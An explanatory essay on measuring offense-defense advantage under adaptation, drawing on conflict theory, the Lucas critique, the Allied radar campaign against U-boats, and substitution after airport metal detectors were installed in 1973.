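# Measuring Offense-Defense Advantage When Attackers and Defenders Adapt

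## What it means to measure an advantage for attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war and international relations, describes how easy attack is relative to defense. Political scientists developed it to explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the starting point for most later work, argued that when attack is easy, states have more to fear from each other and more reason to attack first as a precaution. Early writers were thinking of armies conquering territory, but researchers now apply the idea to many other contests, especially computer security.

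Analysts usually measure a defense by testing it against attackers' current methods and budgets and counting how many attacks still succeed. The result is a snapshot estimate, which holds the other side's methods and spending fixed. But a new defense gives attackers a reason to change what they do. An adaptive attacker changes method, target or effort in response to a particular defense, and the defense may be far less effective against such an attacker, or occasionally just as effective.

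### The cost ratio

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so they often prefer to speak of "an" balance rather than "the" balance. The objective matters because a state might find it easy to black out a neighbor's capital for a day but very hard to occupy it.

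Once those three things are settled, the usual measure is a ratio of costs. Sean Lynn-Jones gave the standard illustration in 1995: if a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) uses nearly the same ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and computer security, still explains the balance as how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other.

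*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) illustrates why the force ratio needed for a successful attack matters. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and a surprise strike would reverse that ratio. If a successful attack requires a 3:1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the strike. If it requires only 1.5:1, the strike changes which state can conquer the other. Van Evera adds that conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms, so "offense dominant" in this literature means only that attack is easier than usual.

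Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance can be measured, or that measuring it is useful. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote partly to answer critics who held that nobody could measure it, and three more scholars challenged their article and Van Evera's in *Correspondence* (Davis, Finel and colleagues). More recently, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for relative spending, the extent of damage, vulnerability, coercion and difficulty. The paper also questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favors, since the goal is to push it toward defense in either case. That seems right about the overall verdict, but a defender who can afford only one of two options still needs to know how far each would shift the balance.

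### Both sides at their best

The cost ratio needs one more condition to be well defined, because an attacker can waste money. If a large army loses to a small one because of bad generalship, its defeat is little evidence of how hard the attack was. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore propose assessing the balance as if both sides used their forces well, each choosing the best strategy and mix of forces that its resources and circumstances allow.

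A test against today's attackers does not meet this condition, because they settled on their methods before the new defense existed. Those methods may have been excellent against the old defense, but the attackers have not yet had a chance to adapt to the new one.

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, which makes the gap easier to see. The function, written F(A,D), gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not specify the units. Investment can be money, military capability such as the number of armored divisions, or the sacrifice each side makes. Success can be the area captured or a yes-or-no outcome. One can picture the function as a landscape in which the attacker's investment increases to the east, the defender's increases to the north, and the height is the attacker's expected success.

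The cost ratio is then something one can read off the landscape. Fix the defender's investment, walk east until the ground reaches the chosen level of success, and compare the two investments at that spot. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, for a target level of success S*:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A,D) = S*)

They divide the defender's investment by the attacker's so that a larger number means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. A companion measure fixes the ratio of investments and gives the level of success that results. Van Evera accepts a measure of each kind: the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest.

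Writing the ratio as R(D) also shows that Lynn-Jones's version assumes the balance is constant. If $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million. This isn't guaranteed, because doubling a defense can make it much more than twice as hard to overcome. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, but not one that covers all of it. The change in the balance as both sides invest more is called scaling, and a single ratio doesn't show it.

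A snapshot estimate is at best one point on this landscape, the success rate observed at one level of attacking effort and one level of defense. It doesn't show how success changes as either level changes. If F(A,D) is the success rate of an attacker who uses the investment well, attackers still using an outdated method will do worse, and the snapshot will fall below the surface.

### A defense against one of two methods

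Suppose attackers have two methods that cost the same. Method X succeeds in 50% of attempts and method Y in 40%, so all attackers use X. The defender then introduces a measure that cuts X's success rate to 5% but doesn't affect Y.

An analyst who tests the new defense on current attackers finds that their success rate has dropped from 50% to 5%, a fall of 90%. The attackers then switch from X to Y, and their success rate goes back up to 40%, so the lasting fall is 20%. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the defense seemed to prevent 450 successes, but it prevents only 100 once the attackers have switched. In game theory, a best response is the choice that serves one side best given what the other side is doing. X was the attackers' best response to the old defense, and Y is their best response to the new one.

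If attackers can switch freely to method Y, which succeeds 40% of the time, a defense that cuts X's success rate from 50% to zero leaves them with the same 40% success rate as one that cuts it only to 40%. The two defenses would score 100% and 20% in the snapshot, but they are equally effective against these attackers. Spending more to push X's success rate below 40% doesn't help unless Y's success rate also falls.

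The defender can move again too. Suppose a second measure cuts Y to 5%, and the defender can afford to run only one of the two at a time. If the defender always guards against X, attackers use Y; if the defender changes over to Y, they return to X. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. There is an equilibrium if both sides vary their choices unpredictably, with the defender guarding against X about 56% of the time and the attackers using X in about 44% of attempts. Both methods then succeed at the same rate, a little under 25%, and neither side has a reason to change the mixture. This works only if attackers cannot see in advance which measure is running. (Games in which they can watch the defender's routine first need a different treatment.)

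| Situation | X succeeds | Y succeeds | Attackers use | Success rate | Fall from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defense | 50% | 40% | X | 50% | none |
| Snapshot | 5% | 40% | X | 5% | 90% |
| After attackers switch | 5% | 40% | Y | 40% | 20% |
| Defender varies between two measures | 24.7% | 24.7% | both | 24.7% | 51% |

The example has so far treated switching methods as free, but it usually costs something because a new method can require new tools, skills or accomplices. If a success is worth $10,000 to the attacker, then after the defense arrives, an attempt by method X brings in $500 on average and an attempt by method Y brings in $4,000. Switching is worthwhile if it adds less than $3,500 to the cost of each attempt. If it adds more, attackers do best to stay with X, and the 90% fall recorded in the snapshot lasts.

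Attackers often pay the cost of switching only once, at the start. If learning method Y costs $70,000, an attacker recovers the money after 20 attempts. Someone who plans ten attempts will stay with X, while a gang that plans a hundred will switch. The success rate across all attackers will then be between 5% and 40%, depending on the share of attempts made by those who switch. If they make half, it is 22.5%.

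Some attackers may give up. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 to mount, whatever the method. Attackers using method X now lose $500 per attempt, and those for whom switching to method Y would add more than $3,000 to the cost of each attempt do better to stop. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, doesn't count the attacks they no longer make. If a defense drives out the weaker attackers and leaves only those who have mastered method Y, the success rate can be high even as the number of successful attacks drops sharply.

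Advantage also depends on the adaptation lag, the time between the introduction of a defense and an effective response from attackers. The defender has a temporary advantage during this lag. Suppose the defense stays in service for two years and attackers all switch at the same moment. If they need six months, their average success rate over the two years is about 31%, a fall of 37.5% from the original level. If they need eighteen months, it is about 14%, a fall of 72.5%. In both cases the snapshot was accurate on the day of the test, and the error was to treat a temporary figure as permanent. A defender who knows the lag can reasonably decide that the temporary advantage alone justifies the defense.

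### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, although they were not studying adversaries. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these comparisons were worthless, however well the models fitted past data. The equations in such a model summarize how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy will therefore change the equations used to predict its effect. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

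Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. It seemed to offer governments a bargain in which they could accept more inflation and get more jobs. Lucas worked through a simple model in which the bargain appears in the data and does not exist. Each producer sees the price of its own product rise and cannot tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising together. It raises output when prices run ahead of what it expected. In essence:

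output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where b is a positive number. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. In a year when it happens to reach 4%, output goes up, and a statistician who plots the figures will find a stable link between inflation and output. Now the government adopts 4% as its permanent policy. Producers come to expect 4%, the term in brackets returns to zero, and the extra output vanishes. The old data were sound. They came from a period in which 4% was a surprise.

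The case of methods X and Y has the same structure. "Attackers use X" correctly described behavior under the old defense, and the analyst assumed it would still be true under a new one.

Two more of Lucas's points apply to defenses with little change. He granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but insisted that this was no evidence of their value for judging policies. Similarly, an estimate can closely predict next month's attack success rate and still be badly wrong about what a defense will achieve over five years. He also warned against relying on slow adaptation. People usually adjust slowly, but an openly temporary income tax surcharge will change behavior at once, because households know that their incomes will recover and so keep up their spending, consuming a larger share of their after-tax income.

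As a remedy, Lucas proposed estimating how behavior depends on the policy, and comparing lasting rules that people understand. He thought people's response to an improvised series of measures would be too erratic to predict. Secrecy about a defense may lengthen the adaptation lag, but by the same reasoning it also makes the attackers' eventual response harder to foresee. If attackers know a defense in full, an analyst can at least try to work out their best response.

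### Overrating the enemy's answer

Past data can also make a defense look worse than it is. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the American gold depository. A statistician with only that record would find no connection between the number of guards and robberies, and might conclude that the guards are unnecessary. But thieves stay away because of the guards, and would reconsider if the guards left.

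Analysts who expect adaptation can err by assuming that attackers switch methods instantly and at no cost. In the two-method example, they would credit the defense with a 20% reduction. If switching costs attackers more than $3,500 an attempt, the actual reduction is 90%, and the analysts may have rejected a very good defense. This error is easy to make under Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both sides act well, because analysts can forget that a capable attacker still has a budget and may spend it best by keeping the same method.

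Van Evera thinks this kind of error is the common one among states, writing that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real". He argues that states that believe attack is easy build larger forces and shift them toward attack, and that their neighbors arm in response. On his reading of the historical cases, beliefs about the balance have affected the risk of war even more than the balance itself has.

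The lasting fall could also lie outside the example's range of 20% to 90%. The 20% figure assumes that attackers will never find a better alternative than Y. A defense that makes their preferred method less effective gives them a reason to look for others. If they discover a method Z that works 45% of the time, the lasting fall is only 10%. If Z works 60% of the time, the defender ends up worse off than before. Neither tests against current attackers nor calculations that include only known methods can rule this out.

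## Radar against U-boats in the Atlantic, 1941 to 1944

During the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) tried to cut Britain off by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. Allied aircraft hunted the U-boats, increasingly with radar, and for about two years each side kept changing its equipment and tactics in response to the other. British and American scientists attached to the armed forces counted flying hours and sightings each month, and German logs captured after the war show how many U-boats were actually present. These records are unusually good, and they let researchers compare an estimate made in one month with what happened later.

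Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, summarized the wartime research for the US Navy. They warned that the only lasting conclusion about the campaign was that each side kept responding to the other. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, re-examined the most closely studied part of the campaign using the German logs.

### Why the U-boats had to surface

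After Germany conquered France in 1940, U-boats sailed from French ports such as Brest and Lorient. On each patrol they had to cross the Bay of Biscay twice, within reach of aircraft based in Britain. They could not stay submerged for the whole crossing, because under water they ran slowly on batteries and had to surface to recharge them with diesel engines, which needed air. Price (2003), in *Game Theory and U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, puts the limit at about 100 nautical miles submerged, followed by nearly three hours on the surface.

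*Offensive Search*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's volume, gives the arithmetic for crossing a patrolled band 300 miles wide:

| Share of time on the surface | Average speed (knots) | Hours to cross | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 42 | 21 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 71 | 14 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 125 | 13 |

A U-boat could more than halve its time on the surface by spending more of the crossing submerged, but it could not get below about 13 hours. The last step in the table adds 54 hours in the Bay to save only one on the surface. The slowest crossing takes about four days longer each way than a fully surfaced passage, a long delay for a boat that could stay at sea for little more than a month without refueling.

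### The moves in order

British aircraft began patrolling the Bay of Biscay in September 1941, and by December the U-boats were surfacing only at night. The radar of the time, which used waves about a meter long, could find a surfaced submarine in the dark but lost it in the last mile of the approach, so the crew had nothing to aim at. Humphrey Leigh, an air force officer working outside official channels, solved this by mounting a searchlight under the aircraft. Bombers with radar and the Leigh Light flew their first night patrols in June 1942, according to official records. McCue thinks they may have started in May, because the German figures show a jump in search results that month and another history gives the same date. Only about ten aircraft had the light at first, but from June to September there were 43 sightings for every 100 U-boat crossings.

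The Germans replied with a countermeasure, a device or tactic adopted to cancel a particular measure of the other side. This was Metox, a receiver that warned a U-boat when an aircraft was using radar nearby. Such a receiver has an advantage over the radar because the signal weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the aircraft receives a much fainter signal than the submarine does. Metox was also quick to produce, because the Germans adapted an existing French set. McCue's narrative puts it into use in September 1942, while his chronology has installation starting in July and ending in December. The lag was therefore one to three months for the first sets and about six for the fleet. From October to January, sightings fell to 13% of crossings.

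In February 1943, five months after September 1942, the British began to deploy radar with a wavelength of 10 centimeters, which Metox could not receive. They finished in April. The new radar had been invented before those five months, and its crucial part, a transmitter tube called the magnetron, was almost three years old. Between February and July sightings climbed to 60% of crossings, and in June and July sightings outnumbered crossings.

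The Germans could have countered 10-cm radar sooner. Their air force captured an intact set at Rotterdam in March 1943, and German scientists soon worked out its characteristics, but the U-boat command did not realize until September that aircraft were using such radar at sea. Sternhell and Thorndike could not explain the six-month delay in their chapter *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*. McCue mentions a historian who credits the discovery to a crash in France in November, which would make the delay eight months.

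Meanwhile, the U-boat command wrongly suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints, some of which made the submarines easier to find by radar. Then it blamed Metox, which did give off radio waves, and a British prisoner encouraged this mistake by claiming that aircraft homed in on the sets from great distances. In August 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered his crews to stop using Metox. Two replacement receivers, Wanz and Borkum, could not detect the new radar either.

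Dönitz had more success with tactics, though not at the first attempt. In April 1943 he told crews to submerge at night, cross on the surface by day and shoot back at aircraft. From June they crossed in groups of three to five, since one aircraft carried only enough explosives to destroy one submarine. The British responded by flying in loose formation, so that any aircraft that found a group could call the others. Losses in the Bay peaked in July, when aircraft sank 13 U-boats. Dönitz then had boats move slowly along the Spanish coast and surface as little as possible. This change came five months after the 10-cm radar arrived and needed no new equipment.

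The Germans took longer to develop a receiver for the new 10-cm wavelength. McCue dates the first version of Naxos to May 1943, but it was so insensitive that when it detected nothing, the Germans concluded that no 10-cm radar was in use. An improved version worked to some extent from October, eight months after the radar's introduction. Good receivers came into service only in April 1944, after fourteen months. The Germans had learned from the delay by January 1944, when they recovered a 3-cm radar from a bomber lost over Berlin. They started on a receiver at once, before that radar had achieved much at sea.

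By then the Germans were relying on the snorkel, a tube that let a U-boat run its diesels just below the surface. It reached operational boats in early 1944 (February in McCue's chronology). Radar could detect a snorkel head at only about a third of the distance at which it detected a surfaced U-boat, and often missed it among the echoes from the waves. The patrol campaign depended on U-boats needing to surface, and the snorkel removed that need some twenty months after the first searchlight patrols.

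| Measure | In use from | Answer | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night radar with searchlights | June 1942 | Metox | 1 to 3 months; 6 for the fleet |
| Metox | September 1942 | 10-cm radar | 5 months; 7 to full deployment |
| 10-cm radar | February 1943 | Maximum submergence | 5 months |
| | | Naxos | 8 months (weak); 14 months for good receivers |
| Fighting back on the surface | April 1943 | Aircraft within call of each other | about 3 months at most |
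| Naxos | October 1943 | Disguised radar approaches | none; aircrews had started earlier |

Maximum submergence is missing from the left-hand column because the Allies found no good answer to it in the Bay during 1943.

### One number for each month

A raw count of sightings says little about how well aircraft were searching, because it also rises when more aircraft fly or more U-boats cross. The wartime scientists corrected for both with the operational sweep rate:

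sweep rate = sightings / (flying hours × U-boats per square mile)

The rate is measured in square miles per hour. Aircraft with a rate of 100 find as many U-boats in an hour as a perfect searcher would by examining 100 square miles. The searchable part of the Bay covered 130,000 square miles. In June 1942, aircraft made 26 sightings in 2,600 hours of flying, while an average of 5.23 U-boats were in the Bay. The rate was therefore 26 / (2,600 × 5.23 / 130,000), or about 249 square miles per hour.

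Here is the same calculation for four months, using McCue's table and the German count of U-boats. The last column shows what someone relying on the old estimate would have forecast, by applying the sweep rate from the row above to the new month's flying hours and number of U-boats.

| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | U-boats in the Bay | Sweep rate | Sightings forecast from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
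| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 5.23 | 249 | |
| December 1942 | 14 | 3,400 | 9.06 | 59 | 59 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 210 | 28 |
| August 1943 | 7 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 24 | 62 |

A study in June 1942 would have recommended more searchlights. One in December would have found that radar patrols had lost three quarters of their value, and might have proposed sending the aircraft elsewhere. A study in May 1943 would naturally have concluded that aircraft had won, and one in August, when each sighting took 1,000 hours of flying, that the patrols were almost useless. Each study could have been careful and correct about its own month, but as forecasts the first three would have been wrong by factors of about four, three and a half, and nine.

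Shorter winter days explain part of the drop between June and December, but they cannot explain the drop between May and August 1943, because days in those two months are almost equally long.

Analysts at the time also had to estimate the number of U-boats, and their estimates give four rates of about 433, 67, 298 and 87. The error is largest in August 1943, when Allied analysts estimated an average of 1.5 U-boats in the Bay and the true average was 5.5. Submerged U-boats cross slowly, so more of them are in the Bay at any moment, and the Allies did not know how slowly they were now crossing. The new German tactic therefore made the Allies' measurements less accurate as well as changing the rate itself.

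The rate of sinkings did not fall as soon as the rate of sightings did. Aircraft sank five U-boats in the Bay in August and seven in May (one of them Italian), but after adjusting for flying hours and the number of U-boats present, aircraft did slightly better in August. These are small numbers, and the improvement didn't last. From September to December, aircraft sank only five more U-boats in 27,000 flying hours.

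The purpose of sinking U-boats was to save merchant ships. McCue judges that maximum submergence protected U-boats in the Bay but reduced the fleet's ability to sink shipping, because crews used up their time at sea on the crossing. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, the introduction to the tactical half of Sternhell and Thorndike's volume, makes the general point that patrols that sink almost no submarines can still be valuable, chiefly because they force submarines into less effective tactics. An August study that recommended ending the patrols would have risked letting U-boats cross quickly on the surface again.

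### A new innovation about every five months

The sweep rate tended to rise when the British introduced an innovation and fall when the Germans did, even after McCue adjusted for daylight. British innovations tended to arrive in spring and German ones in autumn, so day length could have explained the whole pattern. McCue removed the seasonal pattern in two ways, one of which was to estimate how the sweep rate varied with hours of daylight. Daylight accounted for only 14% of the variation.

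He then worked out how the sweep rate changed, on average, after a single innovation. The innovating side gained at once. A backlash followed after six to eight weeks, in which the sweep rate moved past its old level to that side's disadvantage, and then swung back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. Maximum submergence, analyzed separately, kept more of its effect than German innovations did on average. McCue attributes the backlash to the other side's countermeasures, overconfidence, and crews gradually ceasing to follow instructions. Dönitz first ordered maximum submergence in July 1942 and had to order it again a year later.

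McCue also examined how long good and bad spells lasted. Sweep rates were similar up to four months apart but not beyond that, from which he inferred that an innovation changed the contest about every five months. He notes that the correlations narrowly missed the usual test of statistical significance. The pattern after an innovation also calls for some caution, because it comes from 25 monthly figures and, on the British side, only two radars. Monthly data are also too coarse to distinguish a backlash at six weeks from one at eight. The historical lags in the table above, which were not derived from these statistics, suggest a similar interval of several months.

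Every measure in the Bay lost its effect, but a measure can still be worth introducing if its advantage is temporary. The 10-cm radar's window of advantage, the period before the other side had an effective answer, lasted from about February to July 1943. Aircraft sank 27 U-boats in the Bay in those six months, out of 44 in the 25 months McCue studied. The physicist Herbert York had given the name "fallacy of the last move" to the belief that the next weapon will bring a permanent advantage. McCue describes an opposite error, the belief that an innovation is pointless because the enemy will eventually counter it.

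### Choosing between day and night

New equipment was only part of the contest. If U-boats surfaced only at night, the aircraft could all fly at night, and then the U-boats would do better to surface by day. This is the problem of methods X and Y from the two-method example, and the British analysts arrived at the same kind of answer. They wanted a "balanced force", with flying divided so that an hour on the surface was equally dangerous by day and by night:

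(day flying × day sweep width) / hours of daylight = (night flying × night sweep width) / hours of darkness

The sweep width is the sweep rate divided by the aircraft's speed, or the width of the strip that a perfect searcher would cover. For June 1942, McCue uses widths of 13.6 miles by day and 10 by night, and under the rule 61% of the flying should be in daylight. For December, with Metox in service, he uses 6 miles by day and 3.2 by night, and the daylight share falls to 21%. It falls because the nights were longer and because aircraft had to spend more hours searching during the part of the day when they searched less effectively, since U-boats would otherwise choose that time to surface.

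Price explored the same choice in a computer simulation of the Bay from April to September 1943, in which each aircraft and U-boat followed its own simple rules. Aircraft made an average of 747 detections in six months when both sides kept to the night, 275 when both kept to the day, and none when one side chose day and the other night. When the aircraft flew only at night but the U-boats could revise their schedule once a month, detections fell from 747 to 28. When both sides adapted over twelve months, detections averaged between 180 and 184 from all three starting points Price tried.

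That convergence is the most useful result. A test with fixed schedules could have produced any figure from zero to 747, depending on the schedules in use at the time. The equilibrium is less certain. From the runs with fixed schedules, Price estimated that aircraft should do 70% of their flying by day and U-boats 53% of their surfacing. But when both sides adapted, the U-boats ended with only 16% to 33% of their surfacing by day. Price also scored the game by detections rather than sinkings, although in his model an attack sank the U-boat 41% of the time by day and 11% by night. At those rates, the 275 daytime detections would produce about 113 sinkings and the 747 nighttime detections only about 82, so scoring by sinkings would have changed the game's payoffs.

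### Countermeasures that did less than expected

Both sides sometimes gave up working equipment because they overrated the enemy's countermeasures. The first scare came in August 1941, when British analysts noticed that aircraft without radar were sighting more U-boats than aircraft with it, and someone suggested that the U-boats were detecting the radar. Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines, tested this in September by having aircraft off Brest switch off their radar in alternate weeks. Sternhell and Thorndike report that the aircraft made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on.

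Eleven contacts are too few to prove that radar helped, since a result at least this favorable would occur about 12% of the time if radar made no difference. But the trial did count against the theory that radar was driving U-boats away, and later intelligence confirmed that the Germans had no such receivers in 1941. Alternating the weeks was also a good design, because weather and U-boat traffic affected both halves of the comparison about equally, which is hard to achieve by comparing one season with the next.

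Results in the Bay collapsed in the autumn of 1942, and Metox was the obvious explanation. Sternhell and Thorndike suggested that it had worked there partly by giving U-boat crews the confidence to surface at night again, after the searchlights had frightened them into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous. They saw little sign of effective warning receivers around Trinidad, in the Caribbean, where aircraft with radar had a sweep rate of 241 between August and January, against 127 for aircraft without it.

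The monthly figures from Trinidad are less reassuring than the totals. The contact rate for aircraft with radar fell from 507 in August to 95 in December, when the rate for aircraft without radar was 106. An effective radar receiver on the U-boats could explain this decline, but so could the greater caution that U-boats in the area were showing anyway. The December figure for aircraft with radar is also based on only two contacts.

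Naxos caused the most harmful overreaction. When Allied aircrews learned of it in late 1943, many assumed that 10-cm radar was finished, and several squadrons turned their sets off completely. Sternhell and Thorndike compared night contacts in the Bay from October 1943 to January 1944 with the number expected from earlier months. Of 149 expected contacts, 46 led to U-boat sightings, 65 were probably U-boats that disappeared from the radar before anyone saw them, and 38 never appeared on the radar. Even if Naxos caused the whole shortfall, it cut sightings by no more than 69%. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the reduction across all areas, by day and by night, was more likely 25% to 50%.

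Radar was still well worth using at that level. In McCue's model, it has a sweep width of 10 miles at night, compared with about 1 mile for an unaided lookout. If Naxos removes 69% of the radar's width, 3.1 miles are left, so a squadron that switched off its radar because of Naxos reduced its sweep width more than Naxos could have.

The fear came from a plausible piece of reasoning: the receiver reaches farther than the radar, so the U-boat will always dive in time. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the wartime group, showed why this is wrong. Detection is a matter of chance at any distance, and sometimes the side with the shorter reach is first. Under his assumptions, if W is the radar's sweep width and V the receiver's, the radar's remaining width is

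W² / √(W² + V²)

McCue gives Naxos a width of 30 miles, three times that of the radar. With that width, the formula reduces the radar's width from 10 miles to 3.2, a loss of 68%. Prisoners' reports of the early sets suggest a Naxos width of 16 to 20 miles, which gives a loss of about half. The close match between 68% and 69% may be luck, because both figures rest on rough assumptions. By either figure, though, the radar kept some of its value against a receiver with far greater reach.

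German crews made a similar mistake about their own transmissions. Many U-boats carried a radar that could warn them of aircraft, but captains rarely used it because they feared the Allies would trace the signal. The Allies did not yet have enough tracing equipment for this to be a serious danger.

### Convoys and the U-boats' choice of sea

Convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing under escort, also needed aircraft overhead. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, another of the wartime chapters, says convoys protect ships because a navy can concentrate its escorts and a submarine has fewer separate targets to find. According to *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, if each convoy has n ships, a submarine meets only about 1/n as many convoys as it would meet ships sailing alone, and n could be as large as 50 or 100.

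The wartime argument for larger convoys follows from this. If U-boats sink four ships from any convoy they find, they sink 20% of a convoy of 20 ships but only 5% of a convoy of 80. Larger convoys also need fewer escorts per ship, because the perimeter the escorts guard grows with the square root of the number of ships. A convoy four times as large needs only twice as many escorts.

The weak point is the assumption that U-boats sink the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy. That was reasonable while individual commanders slipped in among the ships and picked their targets. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines an alternative that worried the Royal Navy's analysts in the winter of 1942–43, in which U-boats would stand off and fire salvos of torpedoes into the mass of ships. This method was better suited to attacking large, dense convoys.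 The paper's simulation supports the Navy's finding that the change would have greatly increased the number of ships sunk, so the safety of large convoys depended partly on the tactics the Germans chose.

The U-boats adapted by moving. In early 1942 they sank ships in large numbers off the American east coast, where many still sailed alone. As convoys and patrols spread there, the U-boats left US coastal waters, and they were gone by October. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, the chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's volume on the following months, records that total shipping losses continued at the same high level, with more than 100 U-boats at sea in the Atlantic and a heavy campaign against the convoys to Britain. Measuring the defense only by losses off the American coast would therefore have overstated its success. This was substitution, in which attackers move to another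 target, place or method when one is protected. Criminologists have studied it in much more detail.

*Offensive Search* reports that U-boats usually left an area when more than about 10% of the boats there were being lost each month and a safer area was available. But the areas they left had often become poor hunting grounds too, so the crews may have been looking for ships as much as for safety.

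In May 1943 the Allies destroyed 41 U-boats and Germany withdrew from the North Atlantic. According to *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* (Fisher, 1993), Dönitz regarded this as a temporary setback until he had better weapons. His boats returned in September with a torpedo that homed in on the sound of a ship's propeller, but their comeback failed.

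## How far hijackers and burglars move when one target is protected

Hijackers and burglars are harder to track than the U-boats that left the American coast in 1942, which the Allies could locate by the ships the U-boats sank elsewhere. Someone who gives up on one target may turn to another, perhaps in a different town or by a different method, or may stop, and crime records rarely show which. Economists who study terrorism call this switching substitution, and they found a good deal of it after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Criminologists, who call it displacement, have usually found little of it when police concentrate on the places with the most crime.

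### Metal detectors at airports

*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counts 124 hijackings of American airliners between 1968 and 1972, including failed attempts. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag electronically for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years. Five months into the searches, Time reported in *American Notes Eureka Something Works* that the campaign against hijackers was working, since nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner since the searches began.

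This snapshot estimate was accurate for what it measured, but the searches were not the only change. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, long the hijackers' favorite destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. American courts had also begun to impose prison terms averaging almost 30 years. Some observers thought hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway. Landes tested this by checking whether American arrests and sentences were as closely linked to hijackings abroad as to those at home. The link was weaker abroad, so the American pattern was probably not just a coincidence.

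Landes estimated that the country would have had more than 2.7 additional hijackings a quarter without the detectors. The actual average fell from 6.2 a quarter to 0.7, so the detectors explain about half the drop. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) used a different method in *Testing a rational choice model* and also concluded that checkpoints with detectors and police discouraged new attempts.

Landes studied only hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what terrorists did instead, using quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack (one involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed the detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became rarer, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building, became more common.

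Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report that hijackings fell at once by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about 4 a quarter at first and just over 5 in the longer run. So for every ten hijackings the detectors prevented, terrorists carried out three or four more hostage-takings of other kinds.

Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, published by Enders's own university, goes further and reports that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one, leaving the total number of incidents unchanged. The hostage-taking figures alone do not support this. A later estimate by Enders and Sandler comes closer, with attacks that killed or injured people rising by 8.83 a quarter at first and 12.38 in the long run. But those attacks include some of the hostage-takings, so adding the two increases would count some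 incidents twice. Partial substitution seems the safer conclusion for the number of attacks.

### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series follows one quantity before and after a known event. The analyst estimates how the series would have continued without the event and treats the difference as its effect. A simple version is

attacks this quarter = a + b × (attacks last quarter) + c × D + chance

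where D is 0 until the end of 1972 and 1 from the first quarter of 1973. The immediate effect of the detectors is c. The term with b allows for attacks that lead to further attacks, for example through imitation, and it explains why the short-run and long-run effects differ. Suppose c is 4 and b is 0.2. Attacks rise by 4 in the first quarter, by 4.8 in the second, because a fifth of the first increase carries over, and eventually by 4 / (1 − 0.2) = 5.

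Enders and Sandler used a vector autoregression, which has an equation for each type of attack and lets each type depend on the recent numbers of the others. An analyst with only the hijacking equation would see hijackings fall but miss the rise in kidnappings. The types also affect each other in ways unrelated to airport security. A group that spends its money and people on a wave of kidnappings has less left for hijackings in the next quarter, and an analyst who ignored this could attribute the drop in hijackings to the metal detectors.

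The method cannot separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of other changes at about the same time, such as the agreement with Cuba. The data cover 20 quarters before the detectors and 64 after, so if kidnapping gradually became more common in the late 1970s for unrelated reasons, some of that growth could be included in c. A comparison group would help, but airports around the world installed detectors at roughly the same time. The counts also come from news reports, as Bocchino explains, so a change in coverage can look like a change in terrorism.

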